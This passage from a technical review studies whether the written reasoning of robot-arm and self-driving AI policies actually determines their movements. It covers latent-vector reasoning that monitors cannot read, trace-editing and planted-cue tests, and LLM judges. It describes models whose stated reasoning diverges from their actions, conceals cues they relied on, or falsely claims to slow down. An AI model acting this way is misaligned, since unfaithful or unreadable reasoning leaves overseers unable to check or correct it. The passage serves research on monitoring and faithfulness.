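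| Delay before each action, driving | 127 ms | 127 ms | 269 ms |

Hiding the text barely lowered performance on LIBERO-Plus or the overall driving score, and nearly all of the benefit came from learning to write it. Lu and colleagues explain that this is plausible because the reasoner writes its text from the same images and instruction that the action expert already has, so the text adds computation but no new information.

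The collision results are less reassuring. TacitVLA was at fault in about as many collisions as the policy without reasoning, while the policy that could read its own text was at fault in somewhat fewer. The two reasoning policies differ by 1.2 points, more than twice the standard deviation of either one's results. With only three runs per scene, this isn't conclusive, but collisions are the measure where certainty matters most for a car.

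This is compatible with the experiment by Yin and colleagues, in which masking the trace did harm, because a policy can come to depend on a trace it could have done without. Yin and colleagues tested whether a policy uses its trace by hiding the text after the policy had learned with it. Lu and colleagues hid the text from the start, which tests whether a policy needs a trace at all.

Text mattered much more when it served as memory. In one task, the robot has to press a button a given number of times, and the current camera image doesn't show how many presses it has made. The policies with reasoning kept a written list of completed steps and read it before each action. They succeeded in 73% to 74% of attempts, against 8% for the policy without reasoning or a list. In this task, TacitVLA's action expert could read earlier entries, and the mask hid only the current step's entry. A monitor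 reading this list sees something that later actions depend on, which is much better than a scene description that the robot discards.

An outcome reward on TacitVLA would provide little training signal for text that isn't memory. The action expert cannot read the trace, so the movement is independent of the wording by construction, and the average direct push on the text is zero, as calculated above. Lu and colleagues mention that the policy could still write its reasoning while the car is already carrying out the action, to aid interpretability. This text might be accurate, since it comes from the same internal representation as the movement. But it would not guide the action, so a monitor who saw a mistake in it would not know whether the car had made the same mistake.

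### A plan passed on as a vector

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkAct*, used reinforcement fine-tuning on a reasoner whose plan reaches the action module as a vector. The reasoner, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, reads the image and the instruction and writes its reasoning. It then outputs eight points that trace where the gripper should go in the camera image. The team trained it with GRPO and the reward

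$$r = 0.9\left(\tfrac{1}{2} r_{\text{goal}} + \tfrac{1}{2} r_{\text{traj}}\right) + 0.1\, r_{\text{format}}$$

Here $r_{\text{goal}}$ measures how close the first and last points of a line drawn on an image are to where the gripper started and finished in a demonstration, $r_{\text{traj}}$ measures how well the whole line matches the demonstrated one, and $r_{\text{format}}$ checks the layout of the output. The reward does not depend on what the reasoning says or how the robot's arm moves.

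Huang and colleagues then froze the reasoner and trained the action module, a separate network with 432 million parameters, to imitate demonstrations. The action module takes the image and the instruction directly as input and can operate without a plan. It also receives a "visual plan latent", a compact set of vectors taken from the reasoner's internal state for the plan. The reward therefore updated only the reasoner, and it affects the movement indirectly, through those vectors. The action module learns to use them only where they help it predict the demonstrated movement.

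A monitor could read the reasoning and look at the eight points. In one example, the robot drops a box, and the text describes the accident and a plan to pick the box up again, which the robot then does. But the action module receives the vectors, not the text or points, and the vectors are unreadable. Testing whether the text shapes the vectors would require editing the text and checking whether the vectors change.

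Most of the reported improvement came with the supervised reasoner, before any reward was used. On SimplerEnv, a simulated manipulation benchmark, the action module alone averaged 45.5% success across three settings. It reached 56.4% with plans from the supervised reasoner and 60.1% with plans from the reinforced reasoner. When the team removed both the goal and trajectory rewards and kept only rewards for answering questions, success averaged 56.9%, barely above the supervised checkpoint.

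This design lets the text and the movement diverge in more ways. The reasoner's text can differ from its plan, because GRPO rewards the text for the quality of the points. The action module can also depart from the plan, and the reward cannot correct this because the module learns to move after the reward has been applied. Finally, the text can go out of date, because one plan covers 15 actions on SimplerEnv and 75 on LIBERO. A monitor might therefore be reading about a scene that has since changed.

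### The pressure for speed

Generating reasoning text may take longer than a moving robot can wait. In Lu and colleagues' LIBERO experiments, an action was due every 250 milliseconds, but the policy that waited for its text took 495. Chen and colleagues measured about one action per second with full reasoning on a fast processor. Policies from 2026 save this time in several ways, most of which leave less text for a monitor to read.

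*Fast-ThinkAct* (Huang, Man and colleagues, 2026) compresses the reasoning of a ThinkAct-style model from about 250 tokens to roughly six vectors. A teacher model first learns to reason in text with GRPO. For each input, the teacher's traces with the highest and lowest advantage serve as examples of good and bad reasoning. A student model then learns to produce vectors from which another language model, the verbaliser, is more likely to reconstruct the good trace than the bad one. The student also learns to match the teacher's internal representation of the plan and to predict the gripper's path. As in ThinkAct, the action module learns by imitation while the reasoner stays frozen, and the action module receives visual input directly.

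The reward affects the student only through the choice of examples, which credits the reasoning and the action together, as GRPO does. If the rollouts in the cyclist example came from such a teacher, the student would learn to imitate rollout A's reasoning, including its false claim about slowing down.

The student cut the delay by up to 89.3% compared with earlier reasoning policies. Part of this probably comes from its smaller size, 3 billion parameters against 7 billion for the ThinkAct model in the headline comparison. A monitor could use the verbaliser to turn the vectors into sentences, but the robot can act without it, and the action module never receives its text. The sentences are a second model's interpretation of the reasoning, so a monitor would have to trust that interpretation as well as the policy.

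Other policies produce no text at run time. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) trains on written reasoning and gradually replaces it with continuous vectors, which feed directly into the actions. *Think Less, Act Early* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to refine such vectors. When both policies took about 144 milliseconds per action, the one with vectors succeeded in 98.3% of attempts and the one with written reasoning in 78.8%. Engineers with a fixed time limit face this choice, but the test is harsh on written reasoning, which had to stop partway to meet the limit and did worse than a policy with no reasoning (91.2%).

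The same paper acknowledges that vectors are harder to interpret than text. It reports that simple models called probes could recover scene geometry, execution state and task progress from the vectors, and that the reinforced version was easier to probe. Such probes would help a monitor who already knew what to look for. For example, a probe for task progress would not reveal that the robot had decided to ignore an obstacle, unless someone had also built a probe for obstacles.

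Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that text is the wrong medium for control. A written step such as "complete the first subtask" covers many separate movements, so it is only weakly connected to the movement the robot needs now. Their policy instead produces "continuous thoughts" that are never decoded into words. The network that generates the movement also has access to the scene, but the team removed other routes that would let it bypass the thoughts. They trained the policy without a reward and required a slowly updated copy of the network to predict the correct movements from the same thoughts. On their two robots, average subtask success rose by 26.3% and 40.4% over π0.5, a strong policy without this kind of reasoning.

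They call the thoughts "verifiable", meaning that another copy of the model can act on them successfully. This is a stricter test of whether reasoning is useful for action than most written traces have to pass. But a safety operator couldn't check the thoughts directly, because only another network can read them.

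## How faithfulness is measured when the output is a movement

A policy's written reasoning may not reflect how it chose its movement, so researchers have to test whether it does. The tests for text models work well because the answer is one of a few options. They need some changes to work on a robot, whose movements don't come from a short list.

### What changes when the answer is a movement

When actions have names, a simple test can measure how much the reasoning influences the choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt from one decision with the start of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different action. Across 396 pairs, the model gave the action that belonged to the transplanted reasoning an average probability of about 0.60 to 0.67, depending on where the researchers cut the reasoning. The action that belonged to the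 prompt got only about 0.13 to 0.17, so the reasoning clearly influenced the choice.

A driving model that outputs 24 waypoints almost never produces the same path twice, even with the same trace. Researchers therefore have to decide how large a difference counts as a different movement, for example by comparing the effect of editing the trace with the usual spread between samples. Scores based on how the probability of the final answer changes as the trace is cut short have the same problem, and some action modules don't provide that probability directly.

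Several movements can also fit one sentence. "Slow down for the cyclist" fits both a light touch of the brakes and a full stop, so the path can change a lot without contradicting the text. In a hint test, the researcher adds a sentence and looks for it in the trace, but a robot may react to a visual cue, such as a shadow or an object's position in the frame. Visual cues are harder to remove cleanly than a sentence, and the policy may never describe them.

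The choice of measure can change the conclusion. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) made an embodied model act on a fixed trace instead of its own. The F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) for its navigation decisions fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. On a task where the model had to output a path, the average error against an expert's path rose only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. The paper treats both results as evidence that the text controls the decision. The navigation result is strong evidence, but a 9% rise in path error would also fit a model that takes most of its path from the image. Path error is also a poor measure of the text's influence, because it stays the same when a path moves from one metre left of the expert's to one metre right.

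The model might also have been copying phrases like "turn right" from the fixed trace. A second intervention tested this by starting from traces the model had written for the scene. Performance collapsed by a similar amount, so the paper concludes that the model follows the conclusion of the reasoning and not just individual words. This test only partly covered the path task, because its traces often don't use words like "left" and "right".

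### A definition based on intervention

Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness formally for a trace with three stages. The policy writes a scene description $z_1$, a justification $z_2$ and a chosen manoeuvre $z_3$, which consists of the speed and steering labels. It then outputs a path $a$. For an observation $o$, an ordinary reasoning policy factorizes as

$$\pi_\theta(a, z \mid o) = \pi_\theta(a \mid z, o)\prod_{k=1}^{3}\pi_\theta(z_k \mid z_{<k}, o)$$

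where $z_{<k}$ means the stages before stage $k$. The observation appears in every factor, so the policy can use the camera image at every stage, including when it outputs the path. In their ideal faithful policy, each stage depends only on the one before it:

$$\pi_\theta(a, z \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\; p(z_2 \mid z_1)\; p(z_3 \mid z_2)\; p(a \mid z_3)$$

To find out whether a policy works like this, a researcher has to overwrite part of the trace. Suppose the researcher replaces the justification with another text, $z_2'$. If the policy is mechanistically faithful, then

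$$p(a \mid o,\, z_1,\, \mathrm{do}(z_2')) = \sum_{z_3} p(z_3 \mid z_2')\; p(a \mid z_3)$$

Here $\mathrm{do}$ means that the researcher inserted the text, and the sum runs over every manoeuvre the policy might choose. The left side is the distribution of paths after the replacement, with the image and the earlier text still available. The right side is the distribution if the policy had only the replacement text, chose a manoeuvre from it, and then moved. If the two sides are equal, the image affects the path only through the text. For example, if someone replaces "the lane ahead is clear" with "a lorry is blocking the lane", the policy should choose a manoeuvre for a blocked lane and drive it, even though the image shows an empty road. An equivalent equation must hold for any replacement at the other two stages.

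No useful driving policy could fully meet this definition. The label "lane keeping" doesn't include the curve of the road, so a planner using only the labels would leave the road at the first bend. It would also be unsafe, because it couldn't recover from a mistake in the description. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong, but adopt it partly because it lets them check each link separately. A more realistic standard is that the text determines the manoeuvre and the image supplies the geometry.

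### Five checks, and what passing them proves

Foutter and colleagues consider interventions generally impractical to optimise directly, so they use a substitute that needs only the policy's ordinary outputs. They call it behavioural faithfulness, and it corresponds to what the earlier sections call consistency. It has five checks:

- **Scene to description, $(o, z_1)$:** the description matches the camera image.
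- **Description to justification, $(z_1, z_2)$:** the reasons follow from the description.
- **Justification to manoeuvre, $(z_2, z_3)$:** the labels fit the reasons.
- **Manoeuvre to trajectory, $(z_3, a)$:** the path carries out the labels.
- **Justification to trajectory, $(z_2, a)$:** the path also does what the reasons call for.

The last check skips the label and compares the justification directly with the path, because a path can fit the label without fitting the justification. For example, a path that slows slightly may fit the label "yield" even though the justification is that the car must stop for a pedestrian.

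For each pair $(u, v)$, let $R(u, v)$ be 1 if the two parts are consistent and 0 if not. A full output $\tau$ passes if

$$\mathcal{F}(\tau) = \prod_{(u,v)} R(u, v) = 1$$

so a single failure is enough to fail the whole output. Foutter and colleagues argue that with a perfect judge, a mechanistically faithful policy always passes. Their proof goes as follows:

1. Four of the pairs are neighbours in the chain. The policy generated the later part from the earlier part alone, so a perfect judge marks them as consistent.
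2. In the remaining pair, the path depends on the justification only through the manoeuvre. Everything in the path that matters for the task therefore traces back to the justification, and $R(z_2, a) = 1$.
3. All five values are 1, so their product is 1. This holds for every output the policy can produce, so the average of $\mathcal{F}$ is also 1.

The first step assumes that the policy uses words in their ordinary sense. Suppose a planner always sped up after writing "yield" and slowed down after writing "pass". Its text would fully determine its movement, but a sensible judge would still fail it. A failed check therefore doesn't prove that the text had no influence, although a policy that learned from normal demonstrations is unlikely to reverse the meanings of words like this.

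A planner can pass all five checks even when its written reasoning doesn't determine its movement. For example, a planner approaching a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting might describe the scene accurately, write that it should let the pedestrian cross, choose "yield" and slow down. But the network might be slowing down only because it has learned to do so at the zigzag lines painted before a crossing, where drivers in the training data usually slowed down. It would then slow down even if someone erased the pedestrian from the image or changed the text to say that the crossing was empty. At a crossing without zigzag lines, it might not slow down at all.

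### Five ways to measure

The consistency checks are one of five kinds of measure, which differ in what they can detect and what they cost.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the trace and watch the action | Whether the text affects the movement | Whether the original text gave the real reason | Access to the text before the policy moves, and repeated runs |
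| Change the scene and watch both | Whether text and movement respond to a particular object | Whether the movement responded because of the text | Realistic edited scenes |
| Compare the plan with the outcome | Movements that don't achieve what the text describes | Right outcomes with a different cause | A simulator or real runs, and a way to score results |
| Judge each link | Contradictions and invented objects | Well-written rationalisations | A judge, and human labels to validate it |
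| Plant a visual cue | Influences that the text leaves out | Every cue that nobody planted | Matched images and many samples |

#### Editing the trace

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, edited the traces of two policies and got different results. In one scene, the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would accelerate because the light for going straight was green, but the car was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow. When the researchers replaced the text with reasoning about the arrow, the car slowed towards a stop, and the error of the best of six sampled paths fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres. DeepThinkVLA, the robot-arm policy that learned from an outcome reward, wrote that the gripper was holding the cream cheese when the gripper was still approaching it. Correcting that statement barely changed the arm's next movements.

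To test this on a larger scale, Karnik and colleagues trained a separate model to predict, from the image and an unfinished trace, whether the finished trace would be correct. They then used its predictions to steer the policy's choice of words, without changing the policy. The share of correct traces from Alpamayo 1.5 rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, and collisions fell by 30.4% on 300 difficult simulated drives. DeepThinkVLA's share of correct claims about the grasp rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but its task success rate hardly changed.

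DeepThinkVLA does respond to some edits, however. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave it instructions that named the wrong object, then replaced its reasoning trace with the one it writes when given the correct instruction. Across ten simulated tasks, this raised success by 47.8 percentage points compared with letting the policy reason from the wrong instruction. Success was still 38.0 points lower than with the correct instruction, while the team had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points.

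The two results are compatible if the policy uses its text mainly for information its cameras don't show. Trinh and colleagues' ten tasks all take place in the same scene, so when the instruction is wrong, the right goal appears only in the trace. But the cameras can usually show whether the gripper is holding the cheese. This explanation would also fit the button-pressing task, where the written list served as memory. A single edit therefore can't establish that a policy "uses its reasoning" in general. A thorough test would edit claims about goals, objects and reasons separately.

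Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, raise two objections to trace editing. The first is that the edited text may be unlike anything the model would write, so the model's reaction to it may be weak evidence of how the model normally works. The second is that a hidden factor may influence both the trace and the answer. Trinh and colleagues partly checked for the first problem by reinserting the policy's own unedited trace at one point in a task. This changed the next action by up to 0.024, about a quarter of that action's largest arm-movement component, so the insertion method had some effect. They didn't measure its effect on task success. Their whole study took about 140 GPU-hours, which is feasible in a simulator but would require a lot of supervised time on a real robot.

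#### Changing the scene

In Foutter and colleagues' test with painted hazards, Gemini also judged the results. It received the original and altered images, the tested model's text for each, and plots of both paths and speeds, but no indication of which hazard to look for. It scored the text, the path and the agreement between them from 0 to 2, and only a 2 counted as a success. Braking and steering away were both acceptable, so the test allowed for more than one correct movement.

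The planner trained only on trajectory error responded properly in its text in 11 of the 66 scenes and in its path in 16. It got full marks for agreement between the two in 3 scenes. If its text and path had responded independently, both would have been proper in about $11 \times 16 / 66 \approx 2.7$ scenes. This comparison is rough because agreement was scored separately, not by counting the scenes where both were proper. Still, 3 scenes are very weak evidence that this planner's text guided its path. None of the four models got full marks for agreement in more than 5 scenes.

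Adding a hazard mainly tests whether the policy notices and reacts to something new. Removing the object that the trace cites, as with the fallen tree, tests the stated reason better, but neither edit shows that the text caused the movement. It would help to combine scene edits with trace edits by giving the policy the new image with the old text, and the old image with the new text, then checking whether the path follows the image or the text.

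#### Comparing the plan with the outcome

Wu and colleagues score the result of a movement instead of the movement itself. They define the misalignment between a written step $\ell$ and what follows as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\mathrm{align}}(o_{t:t+H},\, \ell)\right]$$

Here $o_{t:t+H}$ is what the robot observes over the next $H$ time steps, and $R_{\mathrm{align}}$ scores whether these observations fulfil the step. The average is over the movements the policy might sample and their possible outcomes. If the step is "pick up the soup", any movement that ends with the soup in the gripper scores well.

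Scoring is the main difficulty. Hand-written rules would struggle to cover every step a policy might write, so Wu and colleagues simulate the movement and have a vision-language model judge the result. Karnik and colleagues use simpler rules where sensor readings are enough. They search DeepThinkVLA's traces for words about grasping or releasing, then check whether the fingers move more than 2 millimetres in the right direction during the next ten actions. For the car, they look for words such as "stop" and "yield" and check whether its speed drops within about a second. These checks take little compute and are easy to inspect, but they make mistakes. A car that was already slowing down would pass, and a word search could count "no need to stop" as a plan to stop.

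#### Judging each link

A judge can apply the five checks to thousands of recorded outputs without running the policy again. Foutter and colleagues gave Gemini the text, the camera image, a plot of the path and a speed chart, and had it mark each link as consistent or not. They checked one link differently from how they had defined it, telling Gemini to compare the justification with the image and ignore the written description. A justification unrelated to the description could therefore pass, as long as both matched the image.

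Gemini was also instructed to count a vague justification as consistent with the path if it made no specific claim about the movement. This is fair to a planner that writes briefly, but a planner can also do well on this check by making few specific claims.

Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, a paper published at the EACL language-technology conference in 2026, look more closely at the link between image and text. A judge divides the trace into perception steps, which make claims about the image, and reasoning steps, which draw conclusions from earlier claims. It then checks only the perception steps:

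$$\mathrm{UPR} = \frac{\text{number of unfaithful perception steps}}{\text{number of perception steps}}$$

Despite its name, the Unfaithful Perception Rate (UPR) measures how consistent a reasoning trace is with the scene, not how faithful it is. For a driving model, it would distinguish inventing a pedestrian from drawing the wrong conclusion about a real one. But it gives every false statement equal weight, so getting a parked car's colour wrong counts as much as inventing a pedestrian.

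Uppaal and colleagues also used the checks to repair traces by having the model rewrite any perception step that a detector flagged. On MMVP, a test of visual perception, a 7-billion-parameter model started with a UPR of 8.4% and an accuracy of 35.0%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the detector, UPR fell to 1.7% and accuracy rose to 39.7%. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, UPR fell almost as far, to 2.1%, but accuracy dropped to 32.0%, so a lower UPR doesn't guarantee better answers.

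### How far to trust the judges

Foutter and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with those of four human annotators on 100 traces. Raw agreement can be misleading here. If two people each mark 90% of traces as consistent at random, they will still agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

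| Check, as Gemini judged it | Agreement with human majority | κ with majority | Mean κ, Gemini and each annotator | Mean κ between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image to description | 78 of 90 (87%) | 0.683 | 0.500 | 0.475 |
| Image to justification | 79 of 91 (87%) | 0.523 | 0.385 | 0.526 |
| Justification to manoeuvre | 90 of 95 (95%) | 0.832 | 0.720 | 0.685 |
| Manoeuvre to trajectory | 83 of 94 (88%) | 0.734 | 0.625 | 0.600 |
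| Justification to trajectory | 83 of 94 (88%) | 0.740 | 0.628 | 0.587 |

Gemini agreed with the annotators' majority 87% of the time on both image checks, but kappa was clearly lower for the justification than for the description because chance agreement was higher. The kappa formula implies chance agreement of about 72% for the justification and 58% for the description. The majority figures also leave out traces on which the annotators split two against two, which are probably the hardest.

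Foutter and colleagues conclude that Gemini behaves much like another human annotator on every check except image-to-justification, but they use its labels for all five. The conclusion seems reasonable for the three checks that don't rely mainly on the camera image, but it is generous for the image-to-description check. On that check, one annotator hardly agreed with the others (kappas of 0.26 to 0.27), which lowers the human average. The other three agreed with each other at 0.64 to 0.73, while Gemini agreed with those three at only 0.55 to 0.59.

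Errors also add up when a trace has to pass every check. If Gemini's errors on the five checks were independent, all five verdicts would match the majority for only about 56% of traces. This is a rough estimate, because the errors are probably related and the overall verdict can be right even if one of the five is wrong. About half of the traces in the pool also had errors added deliberately, which may be easier to spot than a planner's own mistakes.

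Uppaal and colleagues found a similar weakness in a different setting when they compared several judges with two human annotators on 300 samples. They used the intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement between raters. Their best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 0.93 for telling perception steps from reasoning steps, but only 0.69 for deciding whether the perception steps matched the image. In both studies, checking text against an image was among the hardest tasks for the judges. Karnik and colleagues rechecked 100 scenes with a different model, which helps catch errors specific to one judge but not mistakes that both models make.

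### Planting a visual cue

Balasubramanian and colleagues adapted the hint test to images, using 100 questions about which of two marked objects is closer to the camera. Some cues were in the text, such as a written hint, asterisks around one answer, or the order of the options. Others were in the image, such as a hint printed on the picture, a thicker box around one object, or the objects' left-right positions.

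Each question came in two versions, with the cue pointing to the right answer in one and to the wrong answer in the other. The difference in accuracy between the versions showed how strongly the cue affected the model. When a model's answer followed the cue in both versions, GPT-4.1 sorted the traces into those that relied on the cue, those that mentioned but discarded it, and those that never mentioned it. Only traces that relied on the cue counted as faithful.

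Models trained with reinforcement learning disclosed cues far more often than the others, whose disclosure rates were effectively zero. Even the reinforcement-trained models disclosed visual cues less often than text cues, and they almost never disclosed box thickness or left-right position. They disclosed cues more often when the cue pointed to the wrong answer, as text models do with hints. The models differed in size and developer as well as training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

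In some traces, the model reasoned correctly towards the right answer and then abruptly switched to the one the cue suggested. A monitor could use such a switch as a warning sign even if the trace never mentions the cue. These switches were less common with visual cues, where a warning would be most useful.

Two tests with ordinary photographs suggest that whether models cite a misleading cue in their traces depends heavily on the kind of cue. In Waterbirds, models classified birds as water birds or land birds, and the background could mislead them. In CelebA, they classified celebrities as blond or not, and gender could mislead them because more of the blond people were women. The twelve models tested cited the background in 41% to 94% of cases. Eleven never gave gender as a reason for their answer, and the twelfth did so in 1% of cases, although many traces mentioned gender.

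Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models disclose a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. But even a faithful model would cite gender less often than the background if gender decided fewer answers, which may explain part of the difference. The background changed accuracy by 7 to 64 percentage points, while gender changed it by at most 10. The Waterbirds results also weaken the link between disclosure and reinforcement learning, because the highest disclosure rate, 94%, came from LLaVA-CoT, which learned to reason from supervised examples.

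A driving version could use pairs of scenes that differ only in a cue that shouldn't affect the manoeuvre, such as the colour of a parked van. The researcher would sample several paths for each scene and count the cue as influential only if the paths differ more between the two scenes than within each one. The trace would then count as faithful only if it included the van's colour as a reason for the path, not just a mention of a red van.

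## What outcome rewards did to spatial and driving models

Two studies from 2026 measured how often a model's reasoning agreed with its output before and after reinforcement fine-tuning on an outcome reward, and their results were opposite. Zhao, Shah and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about photographs (*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*). Its answers improved but matched its reasoning less often. Foutter and colleagues trained a driving planner to reduce its trajectory error, and its paths matched its reasoning more often after training.

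Zhao and colleagues call this agreement faithfulness, but they say they mean only whether the final answer fits the written reasoning, so their score measures consistency.

### A spatial reasoner followed through training

Zhao and colleagues, most of them at Apple, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an open vision-language model. Typical questions are how many chairs are in a picture or whether the lamp is above the table, usually in multiple-choice form. The model never moves anything, so the experiment covers how an embodied reasoner interprets a scene but not how it acts in one.

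A response earned 0.1 for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places, and 1 if the answer was also correct. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward. In one response printed in the paper, a model's reasoning about a bedroom concludes that there is one curtain, but its answer is "2", which is correct. That response would receive full marks under this reward.

The team trained on three mixtures of data:

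- 32,000 spatial questions and 15,000 counting questions.
- The same questions plus 2,100 geometry problems with diagrams. Correct answers to these often depend on explicit reasoning, so the team wanted to see whether they would improve the traces.
- All of the above, with extra text added to 40% of the spatial and counting questions. The text was a caption or the start of a reasoning trace, and was correct half the time and wrong half the time.

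They tested checkpoints from each run on five sets of spatial questions. Another model, Qwen3-32B, then read each response and judged whether the answer matched the trace's final conclusion. A response could match even if the trace had reached a different conclusion earlier or the answer was wrong.

People find it easy to judge whether a response is consistent. Three annotators labelled each of 600 responses and agreed unanimously on 554. Qwen3-32B agreed with the majority label on 91.8% of the responses. Its Cohen's kappa of 0.81 is higher than Gemini's on four of the five driving checks. When Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotators, it was usually too strict. It flagged 41 responses that they considered consistent and missed 8 that they considered inconsistent.

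Accuracy rose during training, but consistency generally fell with all three mixtures, even on questions without added text. The geometry problems raised accuracy on most question sets but did not stop the decline in consistency.

Zhao and colleagues show this by plotting two curves for each run, one for accuracy and one for the share of responses that are both correct and consistent. The gap between the curves is the share of all responses that give the correct answer after a trace that reached a different conclusion. As a hypothetical example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 76% while the share that is both correct and consistent falls from 68% to 64%, the gap grows from 2% to 12% of all responses.

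The random seed, which controls chance events such as which outputs the model samples, sometimes changed the results more than the choice of training data did. The paper doesn't quantify this effect, so its comparisons between the three mixtures are unreliable. The decline in consistency is better supported because it appeared with every mixture, but the evidence still comes from only three mixtures and one starting model.

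### Misleading captions, misleading traces and missing traces

Zhao and colleagues also interfered with what the model reads and writes, in three ways.

- **Misleading caption:** a false sentence before the question, such as "This is an image with five chairs."
- **Misleading trace:** a false start to the model's own reasoning, which the model then has to continue.
- **Suppressed trace:** a filler remark in place of the reasoning, after which the model has to answer at once.

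The caption test shows whether text in the prompt can override the image. The other two tests edit the trace, so they give some evidence about whether the answer depends on the trace.

The team ran these tests on five models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning, all starting from the same Qwen model. Suppressing the trace made little difference. Across the five models and five question sets, accuracy fell in 12 cases, rose in 12 and stayed the same in one. The largest fall was 2.3 percentage points and the largest rise was 6.2. The trace sometimes mattered more on broader question sets. Without it, VLAA-Thinker lost 6.4 points on questions about everyday scenes. All five models were also less certain of their answers without a trace, even when they were more accurate.

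Misleading traces did much more damage, but some models still answered correctly. SpaceR, one of the five, had to continue from the false claim that some yellow apples were at the top of the picture. It wrote that the apples were "in the top box" and concluded that they were at the top, but then correctly answered "bottom right".

Models that coped best with misleading traces were also the least consistent, including on ordinary questions. This makes sense because a model can get the right answer by ignoring a false trace. It can also correct the trace as it writes. Vision-R1, another of the five, started from the false claim that a boat was far from some potted plants, wrote "Wait, no", and reasoned to the right answer. Both behaviors score as correct on this test, but a monitor could trust the text only when the model corrects the trace.

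This ambiguity also affects the training runs, in which accuracy with misleading traces rose over time. Zhao and colleagues ask whether the model was reasoning better or had learned to answer regardless of its trace. Consistency scores for the same responses would help answer this, but the paper's consistency curves cover only ordinary questions and misleading captions.

The suppressed-trace test gives some evidence that the trace stayed useful. Over the training runs, accuracy without a trace improved only modestly and unevenly, while accuracy with a trace rose more steadily, so some of what the model learned seems to depend on writing out the trace. But the model may have done worse without a trace only because it had never been trained with an empty one.

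A reasoning trace can help a model answer a question without determining its answer. For example, a model might list the objects in a room, which helps it count them, and then pick an answer that differs from the total it wrote down. Detecting both the help and the mismatch requires measuring accuracy and checking whether the answer matches the trace.

#### Training on misleading text

The mixture with added text was meant to teach the model when to trust text and when to trust the image. It included both correct and false text, because a model that saw only false captions would quickly learn to reject every caption.

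This worked fairly well for captions. With a misleading caption, the model came close to its usual accuracy, often by describing the scene afresh before answering. It was still more likely to follow a misleading trace. The team suspects that models treat a caption as optional background, while training makes them much more likely to continue a trace than to contradict it.

The trained model's answers were also more consistent with its own text under misleading captions than those of the models trained on the other mixtures. But its consistency still fell behind its accuracy as training continued, even though it had learned to resist false captions.

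#### When the answer is a location

In another test, the models had to draw a box around an object, such as "girl with pink shirt eating at the table". Of the study's tasks, this is the closest to a movement, because the models output coordinates instead of choosing an option. Zhao and colleagues measured how well each box overlapped with the correct one, then added a false hint about which side of the picture the object was on.

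| Model | Loss of overlap, misleading caption | Loss of overlap, misleading trace |
|---|---|---|
| VLAA-Thinker | 6% | 22% |
| Vision-R1 | 13% | 11% |
| SpaceR | 39% | 80% |
| Video-R1 | 52% | 19% |

A false reasoning trace often did not change which option SpaceR chose, but the same kind of interference made its bounding boxes much less accurate. The same model can therefore depend on its trace more for some kinds of output than for others.

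SpaceR's boxes shifted in the suggested direction in only 45% of cases, so the false trace may have caused the large loss more by disrupting the model's output than by steering it. A misleading caption moved Video-R1's boxes in the suggested direction 70% of the time, which is clearer evidence of steering. The test didn't follow any model through training or check whether the boxes matched the reasoning.

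### Closed models were more consistent

Zhao and colleagues gave the same questions to four closed models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Misleading text lowered these models' accuracy less than it lowered the open models' accuracy, and their answers matched their written reasoning much more often. The team concludes that the mismatches reflect weaknesses in current training methods for open models and aren't inherent to the task.

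That seems right, since some models clearly can answer these questions and stay consistent. But closed models differ from open ones in size, data and training, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

The misleading-trace test was also weaker for closed models. The researchers couldn't insert text into the models' reasoning, so they instructed the models to begin their replies with the false text. The judge also read reasoning from the reply, but OpenAI's models reason before they reply, and OpenAI doesn't show users that earlier reasoning in full. A model that has already chosen an answer can easily write an explanation to match it, so high consistency in the reply is weak evidence of how the model reached the answer.

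A model's answer can follow from its stated reasoning and still be wrong. Given an image with the caption "This is an image with zero bananas", Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it could clearly see four bananas. It then decided that the question was a logic puzzle in which it had to accept the caption, and answered zero. A monitor reading this reasoning could at least see why the answer was wrong.

### Two checkpoints of a driving model

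Driving models plan a movement as well as producing a reasoning trace. Before training their own planner, Foutter and colleagues compared two checkpoints of NVIDIA's Alpamayo, one from before reinforcement fine-tuning and one from after. They gave both checkpoints the same inputs from 200 scenes for which reasoning traces were available. An annotator looked at the camera image and both traces, and judged whether the traces differed in substance and whether each one fitted the scene. The team separately measured the sideways and forward error of each checkpoint's planned path relative to the expert's.

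If better reasoning produced the better paths, the paths should improve mostly in scenes where the reasoning improved. Sideways error partly fit this pattern, as the later checkpoint had lower error most reliably where its reasoning was better. But it also tended to have lower error where neither trace fitted the scene and where the earlier checkpoint's reasoning was better. When the two traces were much alike, forward error improved by similar amounts whether or not they fitted the scene. The earlier checkpoint did better overall in only one group, where the traces differed and both were wrong about the scene.

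Foutter and colleagues fairly describe the link between reasoning and driving as weak and inconclusive. Some of these results are weaker evidence against the trace's faithfulness than they may seem, because a planner could learn to carry out the same correct plan more smoothly, which would improve the path without changing the text. The scenes where the reasoning got worse and the path got better are stronger evidence, because they show that better paths don't require better text.

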